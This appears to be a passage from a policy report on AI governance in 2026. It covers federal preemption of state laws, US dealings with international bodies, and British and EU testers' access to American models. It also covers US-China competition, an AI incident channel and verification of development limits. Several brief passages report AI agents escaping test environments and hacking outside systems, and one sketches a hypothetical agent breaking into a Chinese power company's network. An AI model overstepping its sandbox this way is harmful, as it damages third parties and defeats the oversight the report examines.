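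Both state laws already allow officials to let developers follow federal incident-reporting rules instead of the state's own, if the federal rules are at least as strict. Developers would still have to send New York copies of their reports. In spring 2026, Davis Polk found no federal standard that would qualify. The Super Intelligence Force has since told developers to report incidents, and a written version of that instruction might qualify if it matched the states' definitions and deadlines.

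Developers disagree about how far federal law should override state rules. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from binding state rules in return for voluntary cooperation with federal testers. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called the ten-year moratorium "too blunt" that June, and the company endorsed California's SB 53 in September. In November 2026 Amodei asked for a federal law but opposed broad preemption. Anthropic already publishes most of what California requires, which fits its position.

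The midterm elections make that kind of trade less likely. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive, though the new Congress could produce a federal standard. Democrats who control both chambers have little reason to give up California's and New York's laws for a weak federal standard, and Trump can veto a strong one. The September draft shows a possible compromise, in which the states would give up their AI laws and the federal government would gain the power to stop a model. Trump would then have to sign into law the kind of approval power that the June 2 order ruled out.

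## Whether to coordinate through international bodies and with allies

The Trump administration rejects AI rules from international bodies mainly because it says they add bureaucracy and hold American companies back, objections it also makes to state laws. But it has also endorsed a summit declaration, offered other countries American technology, and let its testers keep working with foreign testers. It has mostly cooperated on how to measure what AI can do, and refused mostly over who may set limits on it. Even that cooperation was in doubt in autumn 2026, when the White House asked companies to keep new models from British testers.

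### What the US refused and what it signed

At the Paris summit in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, India and France, signed a nonbinding statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. They called for AI to be open, safe and trustworthy, and for more coordination on international governance. The United States and Britain did not sign, for nearly opposite reasons. Vance argued in his speech there against restrictive international rules, while the British government said the text did too little on national security and lacked practical detail on governance.

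In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to summarise the evidence on AI, and a Global Dialogue for governments to discuss how to govern it. Neither can make rules. On 24 September Kratsios told the Security Council that the US "totally rejects" attempts by international bodies to impose global governance on AI. Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook* reports that the US argued the UN was the wrong place to manage AI and preferred to work with like-minded nations. The Washington think tank CSIS noted that no other country objected when the UN launched the Dialogue that week. Its *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* interprets Kratsios's remarks as scepticism even of voluntary agreements.

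The US also opposed the scientific panel. On 12 February 2026 the General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

The day before Kratsios spoke, Trump had sounded more open to one kind of international work. In a speech to the General Assembly, he promised an American-led effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system. In a 2025 statement in the UN disarmament office's library, the US government similarly predicts that AI will increase confidence in arms control agreements, but calls efforts to control AI through global bodies "counterproductive".

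At the next summit, in New Delhi, Kratsios repeated on 20 February 2026 that the US "totally" rejected global governance of AI. A day later, the US endorsed the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact along with China and dozens of other countries. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) counted 86 countries and two international organisations. More joined afterwards, and Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’* (2026) reported 89 countries and the EU, including every G7 member.

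The declaration covers seven subjects, including skills, scientific research, economic growth, and wider access to AI. In the passage closest to safety, the signatories call "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" the foundation for public trust and AI's benefits. They made no concrete commitments and only pointed to voluntary projects, such as pooling research capacity across countries. Vikaspedia, an Indian information portal, lists respect for national sovereignty among the declaration's main points.

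The US signature therefore did not contradict Kratsios's speech. He had warned against international efforts that were "purely symbolic" or gave up national self-determination, and the declaration at least did not give up self-determination. The signature is good evidence that the administration will sign a joint text on trustworthy AI, but weak evidence that it would accept one that committed it to any action.

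### Exports and bilateral agreements

The administration's main offer to other countries is American technology. On 23 July 2025, the day the White House published its AI Action Plan, Trump signed an order to promote exports of the "American AI technology stack". The stack is everything needed to run an AI service, from chips and data centres to models, security and applications. Groups of companies propose full packages, and the government supports the packages it selects with diplomacy and financing.

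In New Delhi, Kratsios presented this as a route to "real AI sovereignty", which he defined as owning and using the best technology rather than trying to build everything at home. American companies would build infrastructure that the buyer then owned. He added several forms of support:

- a National Champions Initiative to fit partner countries' own companies into the American stack
- new AI programmes at American development and export finance agencies, and a new World Bank fund
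- a "Tech Prosperity Corps" of Peace Corps volunteers to help public services use AI
- an initiative on standards for AI agents, led by industry

Kratsios said the US did not want to impose global standards or lock customers in. Two officials at the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, described the aim differently in an account of the Delhi summit, writing of expanding the American stack "as a global standard" (Torres and Richards, 2026). If enough countries build on American chips and models, American technical choices could become the standard without any treaty.

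The programme is attractive for a country that can't afford its own frontier developer. A government that owns a data centre and runs an open-weight model there can keep using the model even if Washington objects. But the strongest American models are closed, so their developers can cut off access. This dependence on the developer became a problem for Anthropic's foreign customers four months after Kratsios's speech.

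The US has also made technology agreements with individual allies. It signed a "Technology Prosperity Deal" with Britain in September 2025 and similar ones with Japan and South Korea in October. These include plans for CAISI to work with each country's AI testing institute on measurement and standards. They are not treaties, and either side can stop cooperating. In December 2025 the US paused work on the British deal over trade disputes that had little to do with AI. A bilateral agreement is quicker to negotiate than a UN one, but a larger partner can more easily use it as leverage.

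Security agencies cooperate with less publicity. In May 2026 six agencies issued joint guidance on AI agents. Such guidance advises organisations on using a technology but does not restrict what developers release. In Memorandum 11, Trump told the Secretary of State to develop a strategy for sharing intelligence findings about foreign AI with allies and partners. *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), from Fudan University in China, predicts that this sharing, together with early access for "trusted partners", will divide countries into blocs with different access to frontier AI. Allies would get models and intelligence if they accepted American security requirements, and countries outside the group would get less of both.

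### The June cut-off and the G7 summit

The export controls of 12 June 2026, which led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide, made no exception for allies. G7 leaders met three days later in Evian, France.

Zach Meyers of CERRE, a Brussels think tank, said the episode had shown that Europe, Canada and others could be "in an extremely vulnerable position" if they lost access to advanced models. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said on his way to the summit that it showed the need to "build out and diversify". *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026) also reports that Canada had announced a plan earlier in June to help middle powers develop an alternative to the big AI companies, and that the European Commission had presented its own package on technological independence. Both plans came before the cut-off, which strengthened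 the case for them.

The leaders held a working lunch on 17 June with Altman, Amodei, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and the heads of smaller AI companies from several countries. French President Emmanuel Macron called for "better regulation" of AI and warned of "non-cooperation between democracies", according to Al-Monitor (2026). Altman told the leaders not to cede their responsibilities over AI to the companies.

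The written results were modest, and none of the commitments limits what a developer may build or release. The G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) mentions frontier AI in the context of the economy. techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) reports that finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts were to assess its effects on financial stability, productivity and jobs. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, quotes commitments from Evian to share data and "impartial evaluations" and to develop common standards for assessing AI models. The leaders also wanted the G7's group of cyber experts to share more information about frontier models.

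Allies cared most about access to American models. The leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme under which countries or companies outside the US could use advanced American models to strengthen their defences, mainly against rivals such as China. The June 2 order had already used that term for organisations that receive a model before the public does. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said it was in both sides' interest for the EU to use the best models. She also praised American efforts to make companies introduce powerful models responsibly, so at least one senior European official accepted some American control over their release.

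Macron expected progress within weeks, but access appears to have stayed narrow. When Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, Anthropic said Mythos 5 was cleared for US organisations. In September it also limited Mythos 5.1 to US organisations and said it was working with the government to add international partners. Any G7 scheme in place by then had not opened Anthropic's strongest model to allies in general.

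### The network of testing institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024, has continued despite Trump's change of policy. At its founding, the network described its members as technical organisations that aimed to advance AI safety (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and confirmed a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The US, its first chair, is still one of ten members, with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore and Britain.

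Dropping "safety" from the network's name fits the administration's preferences, since Commerce had removed the word from CAISI's name six months earlier. However, Britain had already replaced "safety" with "security" in its own institute's name in February 2025. The new name also describes the network's work more accurately.

That work is about how to test models properly. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists what the members agreed on in San Diego. Evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they start, report their methods so that others can repeat the test, and state how uncertain their results are. They should read the records of what a model did, because a bad score can come from a broken tool instead of a lack of skill. They should also test in several languages, since a safeguard that works in English may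 fail in another language. The members had not settled how much to publish about dangerous capabilities or how to test a complete product rather than the model inside it.

The network met again in Seoul in July 2026, around the time it completed its first best-practice document. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the document builds on existing guides, most notably one from NIST. The US therefore still influences the network's methods, even though Britain now coordinates it. The document is mainly for outside evaluators, such as those the six companies promised to hire under the Joint Commitment.

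### Agreement on measurement and agreement on limits

Measuring a model's capabilities and limiting them are different tasks. Suppose the American and British institutes both test whether a model can break into a simulated company network. One gives the model ten attempts with basic tools, and it never succeeds. The other gives it 100 attempts with better tools, and it succeeds 30 times. Under an agreement on measurement, they would use the same set-up, or at least report the differences, so that officials could compare the results.

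An agreement on limits would determine what happens after a model is tested. For example, governments might agree that no developer may release a model that succeeds in more than 20% of test attempts unless its safeguards withstand a week of expert attacks. They would have to choose that threshold, check that developers comply, and decide how to respond to a country that ignores the rule. The network's published guidance doesn't set limits or cover compliance and enforcement.

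The administration can support common measurement without giving up any power, because each government can ignore the results. This probably explains how the US could reject UN discussions and stay in the network. It also suggests that American membership is poor evidence that the US would accept limits.

Measurement is still useful even if no government sets a limit, since a developer can fix a flaw that testers find. Any later agreement on limits would also need tests that all sides trusted. OpenAI and Anthropic are still arguing over how to measure capability for a limit of their own, and governments would face the same problem with less access to the models.

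But measurement is political too, because institutes choose which dangers to test. A government can leave out a subject it dislikes, as NIST did with AI fairness. Hacking tests that are comparable across countries would not help a country worried about something its partners have stopped measuring.

### The 17 days when British testers lost early access

CAISI's closest foreign partner is the British institute. UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* describes a 2024 agreement between the two governments to test models jointly, share access and research, and exchange staff. They worked together on Claude 3.5 Sonnet that year and kept cooperating under Trump. In September 2025 the UK AISI said that it and CAISI had helped OpenAI and Anthropic find and fix weaknesses, using non-public tools and details of the companies' safeguards. OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two flaws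 in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day.

The partnership continued into 2026. Microsoft signed testing agreements with both institutes in May, and in July the institutes published their joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3.

On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK AI Security Institute until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which had also been involved in limiting the launch of GPT-5.6. A British official confirmed the report the next day. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already kept Mythos 5.1 from the institute. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new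 AI models* (Kelly, 2026) links the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which had launched on 22 September.

A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The official added that "they're American companies". The security argument has some force, because if a model can find unknown flaws in American networks, giving it to more organisations before those flaws are fixed makes a dangerous leak more likely.

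But the policy could not have been as long-standing as the official implied, because the British institute had usually tested leading models before release, sometimes with CAISI. Delaying British testing also hurts the US, because the institute is much better funded than CAISI and may find dangers that American testers miss. After a model's public launch, British testers can use it like any customer, but they still need the developer's help to test it with its safeguards off, and their findings come too late to prevent a bad launch.

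On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. A Reuters summary in the Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) describes the change as a softer stance on international safety work. The interruption lasted 17 days, counting from the first report, but the wait for Mythos 5.1 began earlier.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, conclude that the UK's AI Security Institute can no longer take early access for granted. It has no legal power to demand models, and would need an act of Parliament to gain that power. Such a law might not help much. If Britain made testing a condition of selling a model there, a developer could release the model in Britain later than elsewhere, and the US government could still restrict what American companies send abroad. Taylor (2026),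 in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as keeping a delicate balance between staying in touch with the US and China and responding to louder calls for regulation.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the UK AI Security Institute to rely less on early access to models and do more work that others need. Other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the US, already use its free testing software, Inspect. Washington can't easily reverse that adoption, though it can withhold models from the institute.

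Britain has meanwhile strengthened its ties with other institutes. It signed an agreement with Australia in May 2026 on AI-enabled cyberattacks and testing methods. On 13 October, two days after the Telegraph's report, it announced a renewed partnership with Canada that includes sharing information on frontier risks and exploring coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). These agreements help the countries share knowledge, but neither Australia nor Canada can supply Britain with unreleased American models.

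### The European Union's access and its powers

The European Commission also depends on American goodwill for early access, although it has legal powers over companies that Britain lacks. On 1 June 2026 it confirmed an agreement with Anthropic on access to Mythos Preview. PPC Land, citing CNBC's sources, reports that Anthropic had told the Commission it needed the US government's permission. The sources also said the US generally opposed sharing the model with foreign governments because it wanted to remain dominant in AI. OpenAI had already given the Commission access to GPT-5.5-Cyber in May.

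The terms of the Mythos agreement were not fully clear when the Commission announced it. The June export controls came only 11 days later. They named the newer Mythos 5 and Fable 5, so they did not formally cancel the agreement about the earlier model, but the Commission could hardly assume that permission for one version would extend to the next.

The EU's AI Act, which is separate from access by agreement, applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order and in the California and New York laws. These duties therefore probably cover many models that, by Kaplan's figures, fall below the American thresholds.

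The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their sale, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers*, an August article in The Next Web. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

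The first major use of these powers may involve the year's escapes from test environments. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, after both disclosed that their agents had hacked outside systems. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (October 2026), the Commission had reportedly already asked the companies how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. The exemption makes sense for a model that stays in a laboratory but is harder to defend for one that has broken into someone else's computers. A court may have to decide whether the law's wording allows that distinction.

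American officials objected to European digital rules long before these cases. In a memorandum of 21 February 2025, Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital taxes and regulations burden American companies. That April, Bloomberg reported that the US mission to the EU had criticised the draft code of practice on how to comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. In June, CAISI received instructions to resist burdensome foreign rules.

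Most companies subject to the strictest European duties are American, largely because most frontier developers are American. The administration can fairly complain about this, but the Act also applies to European developers such as France's Mistral. The US also makes rules that affect companies abroad. In June, European companies lost access to Fable 5 because of a US decision in which they had no say, just as American developers may have to change their models because of an EU law.

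### The arguments about international bodies

In New Delhi, Kratsios argued that AI governance should be local because countries have different needs. He said that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies, keeps developing countries out of the AI economy, and gives officials an excuse to centralise power. He compared AI to nuclear power, whose benefits he thinks the world gave up out of fear.

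His warning about centralised control doesn't fit the UN panel or the Global Dialogue well, since neither can stop an American company from releasing a model. International bodies may gain power over time, or their reports may influence national laws, but that is a reason to limit their mandates, and refusing to take part leaves others to set those limits. The nuclear comparison also includes an international body with limited powers. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which the US helped found in 1957, inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that nobody diverts material to weapons, but doesn't decide how many reactors a country may build.

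The practical arguments against using the UN for frontier safety are stronger. Developers release new models every few months, while UN negotiations can take years. Nearly 200 governments would have to agree, including authoritarian ones with their own reasons for wanting control over AI. Governments also can't discuss classified hacking tests in an open forum. A small group of countries with capable testing institutes could act much faster and keep secrets better.

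One argument for wider bodies is that AI can cause harm across borders. OpenAI's agents got into Australian government websites during tests that Australia had no part in approving. Most countries have no frontier developer or large testing institute, so they depend on what companies and a few governments choose to tell them. The UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, said the Dialogue would give every country "a seat at the table of AI". In a speech to the UN, Kak (2025), co-director of the AI Now Institute, supported the independent scientific panel and called this an "incredibly precarious juncture" for AI development. A panel can't test unreleased models, but it can help governments that lack their own experts judge the claims of companies and larger countries.

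Another argument for coordination is that if AI causes disasters, the US may otherwise not be part of global agreements on how to deal with them (Axios, 2025). Governments can coordinate in a crisis without a standing body, but they then have to work out whom to call and what information they can share while the damage is already spreading. Nonzero's *Trump’s Dangerous AI Nationalism* objects more broadly that effective global governance of AI is hardly possible when one of the two AI superpowers rejects the idea.

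The two approaches can coexist. A small group could do the secret testing, while a wider body could share general findings and agree on whom to contact after an incident. But neither a UN agreement without the US nor a G7 agreement without China would limit all the leading developers. Bitter notes that the Evian framework excludes China. For setting limits, whether Washington and Beijing could agree on anything matters more than any summit declaration.

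### Signs that cooperation among testers is lasting

By December 2026 there was some evidence that British access had returned. On 1 December the AI Security Institute published tests in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into its hardest simulated network. The models' safeguards were off, so OpenAI presumably helped with the tests. Tests of one company's models don't prove that access is secure, and when the institute received the models matters more for the policy.

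The clearest sign would be British testers receiving several new American models in a row before release, from both OpenAI and Anthropic. The institute could publish when it received each model and when the model launched, without revealing much about the tests. If it always gets a model a few days after CAISI, the US is reviewing first but still sharing. If it gets the strongest models only after launch, the October reversal has changed little.

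A joint CAISI and British report on a new American model would also be good evidence, because it would show that CAISI can still disclose findings about American models and work with a foreign partner. CAISI has published little since the summer. The assessment of Kimi K3 that it published with the British suited both governments, since neither had to embarrass an American company.

Formal membership of the network is easier to check, but it is weaker evidence of participation, because a country can remain a member after it stops sending experts. It would be stronger evidence if CAISI helped write the next guidance, on AI agents, and then used it in its own tests.

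A written rule would be the best protection against another sudden interruption. The White House could state in the voluntary framework which foreign institutes may receive a model, when, and who can delay access. Until it does, British access depends on a decision that the administration reversed within three weeks and could reverse again when the next model alarms it.

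## Whether competition with China rules out restraint or calls for an agreement

When Trump cancelled the signing of his order on model reviews in May 2026, he said he did not want to endanger America's lead over China. Opponents of oversight use the same argument against longer reviews, state laws and a pause. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also makes this argument, although he helped revive the order. In June he said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Less than two weeks later, he proposed to Chinese officials that the two countries warn each other of dangerous AI incidents.

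The argument against restraint depends on four claims: the American lead is small, the proposed rule would use up much of it, Chinese developers would catch up in the meantime, and keeping the lead makes Americans safer. People who care a great deal about the race can still think a month's delay would do little harm.

### How large the lead is

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. Epoch combines many tests into one index and measures how long Chinese developers take to match each American result.

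That estimate is almost a year old, and it averages over large differences between skills. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the British institute's simulated attack on a company network, in April 2026, and China's Kimi K3 completed it once, only about three months later. But in the same round of tests, Kimi K3 was far behind the strongest models at turning known flaws into working exploits.

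All these figures compare models that outsiders can test. The leading American companies have stronger models they have not released, and Chinese companies may too, so the real gap could be larger or smaller.

### What a 30-day or 90-day review would cost

The June 2 order allows the government up to 30 days with a model before trusted partners get it, and the May draft allowed 90. The table shows how much of the lead each review period would use up if each day of review shortened the lead by a day.

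| American lead | 30-day review | 90-day review |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months (Epoch's smallest gap) | 25% | 74% |
| 7 months (Epoch's average) | 14% | 42% |
| 14 months (Epoch's largest gap) | 7% | 21% |

On these figures, the US would keep its lead through a 30-day review unless that lead had shrunk to a few weeks. It is less clear that the lead would have outlasted the 90-day review. A slowdown of a year or two, which Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk, would be longer than the average lead. If only American companies slowed down that much, China would probably overtake them, so competition with China is a much stronger argument against a long unilateral pause than against a short review.

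The most important thing the table leaves out is that the delays don't add up from one model to the next. Suppose a company finishes a new model every three months and starts on the next one immediately. With a 30-day review, it still releases a model every three months, but each comes out a month late. Its lead shrinks by a month once and then stays the same.

This works only if the company can keep using the new model internally during the review. Amodei's proposed waiting period would restrict that use, so its delays could add up. Even so, Lifland's median estimate was that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, half of Epoch's smallest gap.

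A review also doesn't set back American intelligence agencies, and may help them, because the NSA can study the model from the first day. It may also delay Chinese developers, some of whom learn from American models. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that Kratsios alleged in a White House memo that Chinese groups were stealing the most advanced American models on an industrial scale. One way to copy a model is to train another on its answers to a huge number of questions, which is hard to do before the model is released.

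Other omissions make a review look cheaper than it is. The order sets no time limit on the partner stage, and a company that releases a model late loses revenue that could pay for its next one.

### Whether China would use the time

Chinese developers could close part of the gap during an American delay without speeding up.

However, a shortage of advanced chips holds Chinese developers back, and an American review does not ease that shortage. Bessent said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chip industry, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Chinese developers also face security assessments at home, but these mostly concern politics and apply to public services, so they may not slow training much.

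It is also easier to follow than to lead. A company that is seven months behind can see which methods worked for others, but as it catches up it has to make more discoveries itself. A 30-day American delay might therefore narrow China's gap by less than 30 days.

### Whether leading makes Americans safer

Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks. Defenders with the stronger model are more likely to find a flaw before attackers do. Amodei also believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, but he supports much stricter rules than Bessent.

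A lead over China does not protect the United States from its own models. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were American, and they would have been just as dangerous if China had been five years behind. Pressure to stay ahead may have made such accidents more likely, since OpenAI executives reportedly pressed for faster testing without the proper security checks.

A lead makes it easier to be cautious. A developer with a seven-month lead can spend a month on tests and still be ahead. If the government is unwilling to give up any of that lead, it loses one of the main safety benefits of having it.

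### Dangers that both countries share

American and Chinese security experts argued for a limited agreement in September 2026, in an unofficial dialogue that helps inform talks between the two governments. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes their main example. An AI system might interfere with a nuclear command network or launch a military cyber operation, leaving Washington or Beijing only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked.

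Such an agreement doesn't require trust or an end to the competition. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, because each wanted to avoid a war that neither had chosen, and both continued to build missiles.

Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and enters the computers of a Chinese power company. Engineers there see an attack coming from American servers and can't tell whether the US military is behind it. If American officials quickly explain what happened, identify the servers and promise to shut the agent down, China can check whether the attack stops. Without that explanation, Chinese officials might retaliate.

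A warning channel can fail if a government falsely blames its own deliberate attack on a runaway agent, or ignores a call. After the US shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined to speak to his American counterpart. The channel also depends on developers promptly reporting incidents at home, because the US government can't warn China about an escape it hasn't heard about. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that experts see room for cooperation on cybersecurity and crisis management despite the mistrust and accusations of AI theft.

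### What the two governments discussed and agreed

The United States and China discussed AI before Trump returned to office. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024).

Trump and Xi concentrated on trade when they met in South Korea in October 2025. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on their deal covers rare earths, fentanyl ingredients and Chinese retaliation against American chip companies. The National Committee on US-China Relations (2026) records that an unofficial group of American and Chinese specialists discussed AI and chips that month and considered proposals for more communication between the governments. AI became a regular subject between Trump and Xi in 2026.

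| Date in 2026 | What happened | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 13–15 May, Beijing | Trump and Xi agree that their governments will hold a dialogue on AI | Agreement to talk |
| 20 September, New York | Bessent proposes an alert system for AI incidents to Vice-Premier He Lifeng | Proposal |
| 23–25 September, Washington | The two sides agree to set up an AI dialogue and an incident channel | Agreement, without operating details |
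| 10 November, New York | Bessent says he expects the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release | One side's stated plan |
| 19 November, Shenzhen | Trump and Xi agree that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI | Agreement, as Bessent describes it |

Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) confirmed the outcome of the May meeting from the Chinese side. But the leaders had also discussed guardrails in Beijing and signed nothing, as Stan notes in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026).

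In September, Bessent proposed an alert system to China for AI incidents that threaten national security. He wanted more transparency between "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers", according to *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US left chip export controls out of the proposal and that China did not immediately accept it.

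China accepted within a week. In *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the two sides "agree to establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". They also set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November. The White House also announced the channel, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

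The text does not define an incident, set a deadline for a warning, or require either side to act on one. In mid-November, public statements still did not reveal who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

The governments also described the September results differently. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. This difference is trivial in itself, but it is a reason to be careful with any agreement that only one side has described.

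Trump did not treat the channel as a step towards regulation. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) quotes him as wanting to leave AI regulation "exactly where it is", with the Justice Department as the main guardrail. In November Bessent told an audience in New York to "harbor no illusions" about the two countries' differences, according to Reuters' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue he described included no commitment to slow AI development.

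In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Trump then said he and Xi had agreed to work out joint safety measures, as RIA Novosti reported in *Трамп сообщил о договоренности с Си Цзиньпином о мерах безопасности в ИИ* (2026). The agreement he described was to keep negotiating and did not yet include any particular measure.

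The military understanding may be broader than the 2024 one, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it is also vaguer. Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, then that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". Under the narrower version, a drone could perhaps choose a target by itself if a person had launched the operation. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

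### China's proposals for global governance

China wants broader international cooperation on AI than the United States does. Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. In July 2025, three days after Trump published his AI Action Plan, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China hoped to base in Shanghai. After the September summit, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the two leaders had agreed to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" (Guangming Online, *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship*, 2026).

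These proposals give China a leading role, particularly among developing countries that want access to AI. American officials can reasonably suspect that China wants influence as well as safety. China's technology policy is also hard to reconcile with its calls for control. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Beijing as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI, which no government can withdraw once it is released.

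The US can distrust China's motives and still accept some of its proposals. A channel for communicating about AI incidents would help the US even if China agreed to it for prestige. A limit on AI development is riskier because it would harm a country that obeyed it while the other cheated.

### Pacing and the problem of verification

The July 2026 "Pacing the Frontier" letter from AI company employees asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The US and China would each need a way to confirm that the other had slowed down.

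Training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips, which come from a few factories, and data centres that use a great deal of electricity. These physical inputs are hard to hide, but much of the rest of what matters is software, which is easy to copy and conceal.

| What to check | How | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stocks of chips | Track sales, and inspect samples of chips to confirm where they are | Smuggling, and chips that China makes itself |
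| Large data centres | Satellite images, and records of power use and cooling | They show that computers are running, not what they are doing |
| Training runs | Inspectors examine logs and repeat small parts of the training | Inspectors could learn trade or military secrets |
| Finished models | Testers from both countries run the same tests | A developer could hide its best model |
| Human control of weapons | Exercises and inspections | A software update could remove the human afterwards |

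Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way for inspectors to confirm that a company has obeyed a limit on computing power without reading all of its code. Chips would occasionally save a record of the model they were training, and the developer would keep enough information to show how the training produced that model. Inspectors would check a sample of chips to make sure that nobody was running a secret project. They would still need to know where most of the world's advanced chips were.

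Better algorithms make it harder to control dangerous models by treaty, since Kaplan's figures show that a model can advance the frontier while staying below the 10^26 threshold. A treaty that limited only the largest training runs could miss such models, and lowering the limit would require inspectors to watch more data centres.

Current verification methods therefore suit a ceiling on the largest projects better than a complete halt, which would also have to cover small experiments that are much easier to hide. The incident channel needs the least verification, because a country that receives a warning can often check its own networks for the problem.

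### What chip sales reveal about the race argument

If a 30-day delay is dangerous because it helps China catch up, selling China the chips it lacks should worry the administration too. Trump's policy on these sales has changed several times. In April 2025 his administration required a licence to export the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, which effectively stopped sales. It reversed that decision in July. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue.

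Supporters of H200 sales to China argue that the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and take customers away from Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei. They also note that the H200 is not Nvidia's best chip. These are serious arguments, but the supporters are accepting some help for Chinese developers now in return for a later advantage, which is the same kind of tradeoff that supporters of safety reviews make.

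Suppose, using invented figures, that buying H200s let a Chinese company finish a training run in four months instead of six. The sale would save the company about 60 days, twice the length of the order's review.

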